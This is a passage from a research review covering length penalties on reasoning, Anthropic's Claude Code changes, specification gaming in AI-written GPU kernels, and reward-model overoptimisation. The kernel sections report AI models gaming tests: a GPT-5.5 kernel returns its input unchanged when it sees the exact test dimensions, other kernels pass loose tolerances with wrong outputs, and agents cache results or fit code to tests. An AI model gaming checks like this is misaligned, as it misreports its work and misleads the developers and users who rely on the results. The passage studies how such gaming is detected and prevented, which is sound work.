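The trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on the problems it found hardest as on those it found easiest, compared with 2.41 times for the original. The evaluation cut every answer off at 4,096 tokens, which makes the gains on the harder tests less impressive than they look. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, so it must often have hit the limit before reaching an answer. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 12% on AIME under this limit and 25% after training with the penalty. Ling and colleagues measured 27.7% on the 2024 problems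 for the same model without that training, but with a limit of about 37,000 tokens. The penalty clearly helps a model limited to 4,096 tokens, but we can't tell from these results whether it reduces accuracy without that limit.

The kind of reasoning changed too. Answers became about half as long, but phrases such as "check" and "verify" became two thirds less common. Less checking may do no harm on problems the model solves reliably, but the published counts don't separate easy problems from hard ones.

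The protection is also weakest on questions the model never answers correctly. Xiang and colleagues trained with GRPO, and when every answer to a question is wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the weight on the length penalty, including the discount.

### Whether hard problems need long answers

Both penalties are based on the assumption that extra length helps most on hard problems. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen models by comparing shorter and longer answers to the same questions. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions the model solved more than 75% or at most 25% of the time. It mattered mainly on the questions in between, where accuracy was highest near the average length of a correct answer and lower for answers much shorter or longer. This fits the allocation model, in which extra time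 on hopeless cases is wasted.

These were the lengths the models happened to produce, so confusion may cause long answers rather than result from them. But He and colleagues also trained a model with a simple length penalty, and its accuracy improved on many of the questions it had previously solved between a quarter and half of the time.

Their own method compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves of the answers to each question. It adds a length penalty to the reward if the shorter half is more accurate, or a length bonus if the longer half is. In the worked example, the only right answer to the hard problem is in the longer half, so the model would get a higher reward for writing at length. The method cut average length by 37% on a 4-billion-parameter model. Across the models they tested, it raised accuracy on one competition by up to 4 points compared with GRPO without a length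 term.

A moderate length penalty may even improve accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models under penalties of different strengths. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length, in both programming and mathematics. On AIME 2024, one model scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens with an adaptive penalty, and 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens with no penalty.

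They also measured the accuracy of the answer each model gave most often over many attempts at a problem. This accuracy kept rising as reasoning got longer, even after the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising. Longer reasoning led the models to the right answer on more problems, but also made their individual attempts vary more. A service that takes a majority vote over several attempts could therefore lose more from a length penalty than one that gives the first answer.

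### The argument that poor optimisation is to blame

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA argue that the lost accuracy comes from the training algorithm, not from the penalty. They used a very crude penalty, which gives no reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens, and identified three faults in the way GRPO handles it.

Cutting off answers makes the rewards noisy, which distorts the comparison within each small group, so the researchers divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch of questions. GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of a token, and the tokens that hit the upper limit were often words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that a model uses to start a new line of reasoning. Raising that limit let the model keep exploring. Early in training, nearly half of the questions earned no reward on any of 16 attempts, mostly because the answers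 were too long. The hard problem in the worked example would be among them because its only right answer has 13,000 tokens. The researchers discarded these questions, along with those the model always got right, and drew others until the batch was full. As answers became shorter, harder questions could enter the training.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | Average tokens over five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
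| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 84.3% → 87.0% | 29.8% → 34.4% | 10,499 → 2,466 (−77%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 93.6% → 94.2% | 55.4% → 55.6% | 7,747 → 2,405 (−69%) |
| Nemotron 8B | 95.4% → 95.0% | 66.4% → 63.5% | 5,996 → 2,735 (−54%) |

Both DeepSeek models became at least as accurate as before on all five tests. Such large cuts are possible partly because much of the original text did not help the models reach an answer. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 736 steps of reasoning on AIME when its answer was wrong and 245 when it was right. After training, it averaged 131 and 108.

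Nemotron, a stronger model to begin with, is an exception. Its average accuracy over the five tests stayed at 73.4% after training, but its AIME score fell by nearly three points while its scores on three other tests rose slightly. Chance could explain some of this fall. Liu and colleagues attribute it to public training questions that were too easy for the model. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaled down, to the original model. This version's answers were still 46% shorter than the original's.

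The comparison with the original models doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra training on 40,000 competition problems. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) includes the necessary control, a model trained with ordinary GRPO. On the mathematics test where DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model scored lowest, accuracy was 39.4% originally, 44.7% after ordinary GRPO, and 46.9% after training with a method that also rewards brevity. The model trained for brevity used 8,582 tokens per answer, about a third fewer than the one trained with ordinary GRPO.

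So a length penalty need not lower accuracy, even on hard problems. But the penalty still matters, even with better optimisation. When Liu and colleagues tried several penalties with their improved algorithm, each gave a different balance between length and accuracy, and none improved both. Once training has removed the wasted text, a stronger penalty can shorten the output further only by cutting useful reasoning.

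### Charging only for right answers

A natural way to keep short wrong answers from earning too much is to ignore the length of wrong answers. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, were early users of this approach, as were Ling and colleagues. In a common form, given in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a right answer earns 1 − γ × length and a wrong one earns 0. If γ were 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, the 13,000-token right answer would earn −0.3, less than any wrong answer, so developers have to keep γ small.

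*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 reward formulas by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each for 1,200 steps. In all eight runs where the reward for wrong answers varied continuously with length, both response length and accuracy eventually collapsed. With a plain length penalty, the model's score on MATH-500 fell only from 88.8% to 86.8% in the first 400 steps, but by the end it was 68.0% and the model wrote a tenth as much. Its accuracy also fell from 76.4% to 40.2% on MATH-Hard, a larger set of hard problems, and from 30% to zero on AIME 2025.

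They attribute the collapses to the cancelling of λ described above. When every answer in a group is wrong, the shortest gets a large advantage however small the length penalty. This shortens the model's reasoning further, which produces more wrong answers. The explanation fits the run with the plain penalty, but it fits some of the other runs less well, because the formula printed for them gives longer wrong answers a slightly higher reward. Unless the formula is a misprint, something else must have contributed to those collapses.

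Penalising length only in correct answers was safer, but accuracy still fell. Lee and colleagues ran this version twice from different random starting points, and one run collapsed to 59.6% on MATH-500. The other finished at 84.4%, 4.4 points below the original model. On OlympiadBench, a set of 674 harder competition problems, the same run scored 33.2%, compared with 55.3% for the original.

They then added two safeguards. The length a right answer has to beat now follows the model's recent average, so the bonus for brevity doesn't keep growing as answers get shorter. The size of the bonus also falls by 5% when training accuracy has dropped by two points or more, and otherwise rises by 2%. With these changes, MATH-500 accuracy was 88.4% and answers were 62% shorter. The test grades its problems from 1 to 5:

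| Level | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 97.7% → 97.7% | 2,814 → 603 |
| 2 | 95.6% → 96.7% | 3,266 → 845 |
| 3 | 91.4% → 92.4% | 4,374 → 1,580 |
| 4 | 89.8% → 90.6% | 6,062 → 2,071 |
| 5 (hardest) | 78.4% → 74.6% | 8,404 → 3,986 |

The loss at level 5 barely changes the average. It may be largely chance, because accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.1% on the 1,324 problems of MATH-Hard. The second safeguard reacts to average accuracy, so it would not reliably catch such a loss if it were real.

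Developers of general-purpose models have begun to combine these ideas. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalises only answers close to the maximum length. The penalty for correct answers shrinks as the solve rate falls. Wrong answers receive a fixed penalty, and those that reach the maximum length always receive the full penalty.

### Scores for efficient reasoning

Some researchers use a single score to compare models made more concise. Zhu and Li's (2025) survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, describes one that divides the square of accuracy by average output length. Squaring is meant to protect accuracy, but a model that halves its average output length can lose 29% of its correct answers without scoring lower.

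Applied to Lee and colleagues' results on MATH-500, this score favours the collapsed model:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens | Accuracy² ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 5,553 | 1.4 |
| Right answers only, with safeguards | 88.4% | 2,134 | 3.7 |
| Plain charge, after collapse | 68.0% | 561 | 8.2 |

The model that could no longer solve a single AIME problem scores more than twice as high as the one that kept its accuracy.

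### Outside mathematics

Most of this research uses mathematics because a program can check the answers. There is less evidence from other subjects, and it is more mixed. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that a model trained to be brief only on mathematics also gave shorter answers to many other kinds of task, often with no loss of performance. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) reports that training DeepScaleR with a limit of about 4,000 tokens slightly raised its average accuracy in mathematics but lowered it on three tests of general reasoning, which a developer who tested only mathematics would have missed.

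*Hint Tuning* (2026) presents a method that avoids this loss by giving up the saving in some subjects. The trained model wrote much less on familiar mathematics but as much as before or more on programming and science questions, and its accuracy held. Telling the original model to keep within a budget shortened its answers in every subject and clearly reduced its accuracy in science.

The broadest comparison is by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*. They tested models before and after various methods of shortening their reasoning. One test measured how often a model responded safely to 400 harmful requests, and another how often it recognised that a text didn't contain the answer to a question. A third covered general knowledge in 29 languages. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model:

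| Version | Safe responses | Recognises unanswerable questions | Accuracy in 29 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| L1 (trained to keep to an exact length) | 58.8% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| Told to be concise | 63.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| TokenSkip (leaves out less important tokens) | 65.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% |
| Trained on preferences for short, good answers | 65.0% | 75.0% | 65.6% |

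L1 improved the model on two tests but made it markedly worse on safety, with about 40 fewer safe responses. On a smaller model, L1 barely changed safety but lowered the score for unanswerable questions from 51.0% to 34.6%. An automatic judge classified the responses as safe or unsafe, and it agreed with human judges on 90% of a sample of 513.

Asking the model to be concise made its responses to harmful requests longer on average, yet fewer of them were safe, so shortness itself may not be the cause. Zeng and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that retraining may overwrite some of what the model learned about refusing, or that cutting its reasoning removes the stage at which it would have considered the harm. They also found that training another 8-billion-parameter model on preferences for short, good answers raised its share of safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2%, so a model can be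 trained to be both briefer and safer.

Zeng and colleagues use their own composite score, which multiplies the square of relative accuracy by the square root of the reduction in length. Any value above 1 counts as a net benefit. They recommend calculating it separately for each test, because a combined figure would hide L1's loss of safety behind its gain in languages. Even a separate score can count a loss of safety as a net benefit. One shortened 32-billion-parameter model gave 54.2% safe responses, down from 64.2%, but scored 1.02 for safety because its text was half as long. The language results are also averages over all 29 languages, so they don't show whether results in any one language got worse.

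### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic's changes to Claude Code, described in the first section, were also meant to make answers faster and shorter. The company changed the product's settings and instructions rather than retraining the model with a length penalty, but it still had to judge how much quality it was giving up.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because users had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Medium effort avoided most of these long waits and made customers' usage allowances last longer. In this case, Anthropic's tests had detected the slight loss of intelligence and missed only how much users would mind it. When users complained about the change, the company first tried to make the effort setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on medium. It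 then restored high effort, and later chose a still higher default for the newer Opus 4.7.

The April 16 word limit was meant to help prepare for Opus 4.7, which writes more than its predecessor. Anthropic says the extra writing makes the model smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. The limit was one line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the product gives the model. The original evaluations didn't detect the damage, but the broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic blames the line in combination with other prompt changes, so the line alone might have done less harm.

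The caching fault of March 26 differs from these two because it was a bug. After an hour without activity, the saved copy of a session expires and the system has to process the whole conversation again, so deleting old reasoning once at that point would have reduced the computation needed to resume. The faulty code kept repeating the deletion, which made the saved copy useless each time and probably increased computation overall. Anthropic believes the repeated loss of the saved copy is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

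The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, so tests could easily miss it, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

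The company now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change. It also promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for any change that might reduce intelligence, and said more of its staff would use the same version as customers.

Anthropic has not named the evaluation that fell by 3% or described its tasks. It also gave no results by difficulty, programming language or type of user for any of the three changes. Difficult work plausibly suffered most from the lower effort and the word limit, given Anthropic's remark about hard problems and users' willingness to accept lower effort on simple tasks. No published measurement confirms this, and the loss could equally have been concentrated in some kind of task that isn't especially hard.

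## Specification gaming when code is scored on speed

AI models also rewrite programs to make them faster. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so a program can save time by getting the others wrong. This is an example of specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means satisfying an objective as written in a way its designer did not intend. It can happen even though a program that gives a wrong answer in testing usually scores zero, however fast it is, which makes the score look safer than a length penalty.

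### Scoring a program on speed

Most of the evidence concerns kernels, small programs that perform one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). KernelBench, a benchmark from 2025, gives a model 250 calculations written with PyTorch, a popular software library, and asks for faster kernels that produce the same outputs. A test program generates random inputs, runs both versions and compares the results. If they match to within a small tolerance, the score is

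speed-up = original time ÷ new time

Developers use similar scores in training. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained GPT-5 with a reward between 0 and 1. A kernel that fails any test earns 0, and one that passes earns

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − speed-up))

where the speed-up is relative to code from PyTorch's own compiler. On the test inputs, correctness matters more than any gain in speed, because a single mismatch costs the whole reward. All other inputs have an effective weight of zero. A kernel that is right on every input but no faster than the compiler's code earns 0.55. One that is twice as fast, but wrong on every input outside the test, earns 0.77.

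### A kernel that returned its input

ReLU, one of the simplest operations in a neural network, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so (−0.2, 0.7) becomes (0, 0.7). KernelBench tests it on a table of 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, about 1.6 billion numbers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. None of them is negative, so the correct output is identical to the input.

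Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found that GPT-5.5 had exploited the standard test for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its program checks whether the input table has the exact dimensions used in the test. If so, it returns the table unchanged, and otherwise it runs a genuine ReLU kernel. The program passed the test with a speed-up of 374 times, the highest in the benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of every input, the correct output was all zeros, but the program returned the negative numbers.

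### A tolerance larger than the answer

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Each row in KernelBench's softmax problem has 393,216 numbers, so the average share is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) ran its tests at 16-bit precision, where the tolerance was 0.01. That is nearly 4,000 times the average share, so a kernel that output only zeros would pass.

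Two wrong kernels passed the correctness check. One divided each row into 384 pieces of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each piece separately. The shares in a row then added up to 384 instead of 1, but a typical share was about 0.001, well within the tolerance. This kernel scored a speed-up of 1.741, and Agarwal and colleagues treated it as their best result for two days. The other kernel filled in only 0.3% of the output and scored a speed-up of 283. The researchers investigated it because no real softmax could run that fast.

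The ReLU test contained no negative numbers, so it could not detect errors on them. The softmax test included the affected inputs, but its tolerance was too loose to detect the errors.

Agarwal and colleagues found that an output of zeros would pass on four of the 60 problems they checked at 16-bit precision. They nearly made the same mistake in the first draft of their own benchmark, where the largest correct value for one problem was 0.0125, only just above the tolerance.

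### How often it happens

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents at NVIDIA on 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. They rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for breaking the rules or exploiting the test. The most common fault, found in 6.4% of submissions, was lowered numerical precision. These submissions did a calculation in, say, 16 bits where the problem called for 32, then converted the result back. Most of the other rejected submissions shortened the recorded time without speeding up the calculation.

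Lower precision saves time in the same way as quantization and can be harmless. But the usual 16-bit format can't hold a number above 65,504, so a kernel that uses it may work on small inputs and fail on large ones. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision on problems that don't need all 32 bits, provided the outputs meet tight tolerances.

The 14.5% figure comes from one set of agents and includes only what the checks flagged. One of those checks used an AI model to read the code, and the model can miss a shortcut or flag a legitimate kernel.

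Zhang and colleagues found that on 35 of KernelBench's 250 problems, at least one of seven models wrote a kernel that passed the standard test but failed when the input values changed. Of those 35 problems, 26 were among the 100 simplest. These figures include ordinary mistakes, so they don't measure how often the models gamed the test.

### Specialisation, error and gaming

A kernel can be legitimate even if it works only under certain conditions. One of GPT-5.5's kernels processes exactly 64 channels of data because the problem specifies 64. Fixing the number in advance lets the compiler arrange the work more efficiently, and the kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Two AI judges classified this as a hack because the kernel would fail with more than 64 channels. Zhang and colleagues overruled them because human engineers routinely do the same.

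Other kernels fail through ordinary numerical error. Variance, a measure of spread, equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Computing it this way takes only one pass through the data, which saves time, but rounding before the subtraction can make the result wrong. The numbers 10,000 and 10,001 have a variance of 0.25. In 32-bit arithmetic, both terms round to 100,010,000, so the result is zero.

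GPT-5.5 used this formula in a kernel that passed the standard test. The table compares its largest errors with those of the ReLU shortcut when Zhang and colleagues changed the input values. The tolerance was 0.001.

| Test inputs | ReLU shortcut | One-pass variance |
|---|---|---|
| Original, between 0 and 1 | none | below 0.0001 |
| Three times as large | none | 0.236 |
| A hundredth of the size | none | 0.089 |
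| Signs reversed | 1.0 | not reported |

Nothing in the variance kernel refers to the test, and the formula is a well-known source of error for human programmers. Zhang and colleagues consider the ReLU shortcut deliberate because its program checks for the exact test dimensions and has a correct kernel for any others. Checking dimensions proves little by itself, since legitimate specialised kernels do it too. The stronger evidence is that the program skips the calculation only where the test would not detect it.

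An agent's record of its work can be better evidence of intent than the finished code, because it may show the agent studying the test and changing the program to fit it. *SpecBench* (2026) sets intent aside and counts an optimisation as reward hacking if it improves a public measure of speed but not a private one. This rule is easier to apply, but it groups honest mistakes with deliberate shortcuts. A score based on speed rewards both, since the variance formula also saves time and passes the test.

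Knowing what a kernel was supposed to do helps distinguish specialisation from error. In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) argues that engineers should write down the valid inputs, the permitted error and the calculation that defines a right answer. If the ReLU problem had limited inputs to values between 0 and 1, returning the table unchanged would have been an excellent optimisation. It set no such limit, so negative numbers are valid inputs and the program is wrong.

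Some gaming leaves the outputs correct. During training, Tehrani and colleagues saw programs that called PyTorch's existing routine and then passed the result through a new kernel that only copied it. The model would earn a reward for a kernel that did no useful work.

### How a speed-up of 3.13 became 1.49

The Japanese company Sakana AI built a system in which language models propose kernels, test them and use the successful ones as examples for the next round. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average was 1.49 after they excluded tasks they considered contaminated.

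The two figures are averages over different sets of tasks, so they don't show that more than half of the speed came from wrong answers. Lange and colleagues removed nearly 90 of the 200 tasks. They dropped some because the outputs were close to zero or hardly depended on the inputs, which makes errors difficult to detect. They dropped about 60 only because an AI model judged the original PyTorch program inefficient.

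One excluded task multiplies a table by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along its diagonal. The original program builds the whole matrix and multiplies by every entry, including the zeros. The new kernel multiplies each row of the table by one number from the diagonal and runs 51 times as fast. It gives the right answer for any ordinary input, and an engineer would find it useful.

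Another task ends by applying softmax to one number at a time, which always gives 1, so the final output is the same for every input. The system's kernel writes that constant and scores 124. Both kernels produce correct outputs and score highly because the tasks were badly chosen, although Lange and colleagues present them as examples of cheating. The paper does not report how much of the fall from 3.13 to 1.49 came from kernels that gave wrong answers.

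Zhang and colleagues found a similar mixture of causes. GPT-5.5's kernels had an average speed-up of 1.43 under the standard rules but 0.88 under the study's stricter rules, which is slower than PyTorch. Most of the difference came from making the comparison fairer by turning on a PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on recent processors with little loss of accuracy. The standard rules leave it off. On problems that combine several operations, turning the setting on cut the speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and testing new input values lowered it only to 0.85. On the simplest problems, the new values mattered more and cut the speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17 before any change to the setting.

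Evaluators can also keep a suspect task and replace the suspect kernel. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) did this with an archive of about 30,000 kernels published by Sakana AI. For each of 59 problems, a reviewing program checked the kernels that had passed the tests, from fastest to slowest, until it found one that neither gamed the test nor simply called PyTorch. This allows systems to be compared on the same tasks, but the result depends on how well the program recognises gaming.

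### Held-out values and shapes

The most direct remedy is to test kernels on inputs the model could not have prepared for. These can differ from the original inputs in their values or shape (the dimensions of the table).

Testing with new shapes would not expose the ReLU shortcut, because the program that uses it runs a correct kernel whenever the dimensions change. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the shapes fixed and changed the values, which also avoided penalising legitimate specialisation. Reversing the signs of the values caught the most failures.

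Testing a kernel on new shapes also shows whether its speed gain carries over, which matters to anyone who needs it for many shapes. Lange and colleagues optimised kernels for one shape and timed them on others. Much of the speed gain disappeared on two simple operations but held up on a more complex block of an image classifier. It is fairer to include all the required shapes in the problem from the start than to fail a kernel later for a shape nobody had mentioned. Lin and colleagues, for example, include about 16 shapes in a typical problem, with text lengths from 128 to 8,192 tokens.

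Random values can also miss errors that real data would reveal. Zhang and colleagues had two AI judges read the 453 kernels that passed the new tests and still beat PyTorch. The judges agreed on six suspected hacks, and four remained after human review. One of the four, by the model Kimi K2.6, ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch. It computes the average of

max(0, 1 − prediction × target)

over a table with 32,768 rows and columns. Each column has its own target, but the kernel applies the targets to the rows instead. With over a billion random predictions, the two averages are almost the same. On a small table with a row of ones above a row of zeros, and targets of 1 and −1, the right answer would be 1 and the kernel's answer 0.5.

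Another of the four kernels is harder to fault. It computes the running products along each row and stops when the product reaches zero. The random test values were small enough for this to happen early, which saved a lot of time. Multiplying zero by any finite number gives zero, so the kernel's answers are wrong only if an infinite or undefined value comes later in the row. It therefore looks more like a specialised kernel than a cheat.

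KernelBench shows models how the test inputs are generated. When Zhang and colleagues removed this information and asked for new kernels, all four problems disappeared. This suggests that the models had been relying on it, although a second attempt alone might have fixed a simple mistake. To hide the information, engineers had to write a new description for each problem, and models lose the exact dimensions they need for legitimate specialisation.

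### Tighter tolerances

A smaller tolerance would catch more wrong kernels, but it would also reject correct ones. Computers round after each addition, so adding a million numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. Zhang and colleagues estimate that correct kernels can differ from PyTorch by up to about 0.0006. When they tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of the simplest problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. Its average speed-up rose from 0.90 to 1.25, because the rejected kernels were mostly slow. Even the tighter tolerance would accept zeros as the answer to the softmax problem.

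Agarwal and colleagues instead divide the overall size of the error by the overall size of the correct output, measuring each as the square root of the sum of squares, and require a result below 2%. An output of all zeros has an error of 100%. They also compare the largest single error with the largest correct value, check how much of the output the kernel filled in, and test for known properties of the operation, such as each softmax row adding up to 1.

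Relative error can still miss mistakes in small values when other values are large. Suppose the correct output has one value of 1,000 and a hundred values of 1. A kernel that gets the large value right but doubles all the small ones has an overall error of 10 out of about 1,000, or 1%, and would pass. Its largest single error is only 0.1% of the largest value, so it would pass that check too. Measuring each error relative to its own correct value would catch this, but then a tiny rounding error looks enormous when the correct value is close to zero. In an early version of their checks, Agarwal and colleagues found three correct kernels that appeared to be wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

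### Physical limits on speed

A processor can do only so many calculations per second and move only so much data. Lin and colleagues use these limits to estimate the shortest possible time for each problem:

shortest time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

A genuine kernel for the ReLU problem has to read 1.6 billion four-byte numbers and write as many back, which is about 12.9 billion bytes in all. The processor that Zhang and colleagues used can move 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A 374-fold speed-up would be real only if PyTorch took at least a second to do the same job.

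Lin and colleagues inspect any kernel that beats its estimated speed limit. They also use the limit in their main score, which gives 0.5 to a kernel that matches a strong existing version and approaches 1 as the kernel nears the limit. A legitimate kernel could also beat the limit by exploiting repeated or predictable data, because the estimate depends on the data's dimensions and not its values. The check also misses incorrect kernels that are only moderately fast. It would be useful against the softmax kernel that scored 283, but a score of 1.741 looked plausible enough to be a best result.

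### Whole programs

Similar shortcuts appear when agents optimise larger software. *GSO* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 105 optimisation tasks from real projects and reported that models were trying to overfit its tests. *PerfAgent* (2026) used a detector to remove suspected hacks from its results, which lowered one version of its agent from 24.5% to 20.6% on GSO's main score, so most of its successes remained. The most common hack was to store results and reuse them during the timed runs.

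*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven combinations of model and agent software could speed up 12 slow programs, typically about 15,000 lines long. Some of the first speed-ups were implausibly large, at 108, 110 and 493 times. In one case, the agent had studied how the test used the program and rewritten the code to suit it. Cui and colleagues found seven results that relied on shortcuts, discarded one and reran the other six under stricter instructions. The new speed-ups ranged from 1.0 to 13.1 times, and every verified speed-up in the benchmark was below 24 times.

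One of the stricter rules applies to programs that store values under keys, as a phone book stores numbers under names. A lookup must return the stored value, not one calculated from the key. If the test's values follow a simple pattern, a program can calculate them without storing anything and still pass, but it would be useless for a real phone book.

Cui and colleagues ask whether a speed-up would remain if the test data were replaced with equivalent data. They accept that this test is too strict for a program that will only do one fixed job, where fitting the code closely to the data can be sound engineering. A single expert reviewed the suspicious cases, and each agent attempted each task once, so the seven shortcuts don't show reliably how often agents take them. The review also concentrated on unusually large speed-ups, so it is more likely to have missed shortcuts that saved only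 a little time.

Correct programs can also get worse in ways that speed-up doesn't measure. GSO's developers mention memory use and how easy the code is to maintain. Zhang and colleagues measured memory and found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more than PyTorch did. Such a kernel can run faster in a test and still crash a larger system that has no memory to spare.

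## Learned rewards: gains on average, losses for a minority

A computer can't check whether advice is good the way it can check a kernel's output or the answer to a sum. For tasks like giving advice, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, then optimise the chatbot to score well with it. The reward model learns from many people's pooled judgements, so it gives some people more influence than others, just as a test set gives more weight to some kinds of question.

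### From comparisons to a reward

Developers show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. Training gives each answer a score r, chosen so that the scores predict the recorded choices as well as possible under the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons between them, and a two-point lead should raise that to 88%. The reward model's input includes the question and the answers, but normally not who chose between them.

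Developers commonly optimise against the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers train the chatbot using the score as the reward. Both methods shift the chatbot's answers away from its original behaviour and towards answers the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

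### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of what happens when optimisation against a learned reward goes too far. Having people judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and used those labels to train and test smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether its answers had really improved.

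They measured how far the language model had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero if the model gives every answer the same probability as before, and grows as the probabilities change. It behaves like a squared distance, so they used its square root, d. In best-of-n sampling, d depends only on n:

d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives d = 2.4, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives d = 3.2. The gain in gold score followed one curve for each method:

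- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the size of the early gains and β sets how quickly they wear off. In best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger d for the same improvement, so a given d doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

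The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers often add to prevent over-optimisation, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

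Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the comparisons, and at those lengths the rule no longer holds.

The gold model is a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any harm that comes from differences between the model's judgments and theirs. The experiment also gives each answer a single true value, as if everyone wanted the same thing.

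### What later experiments found

The same rise and fall has since appeared with other kinds of reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The curve found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

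In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from checking answers against a list of criteria. In a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also shows early gains and late reversals, though each of its curves comes from a single training run. According to the paper, reporting only the best point of each run hides the reversals.

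Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

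They also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model of the problem:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

In this formula, σ is the spread in the true value of answers, K is the KL divergence allowed (the square of d), and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. A developer should therefore allow more optimisation only as the data grows, and then only slowly.

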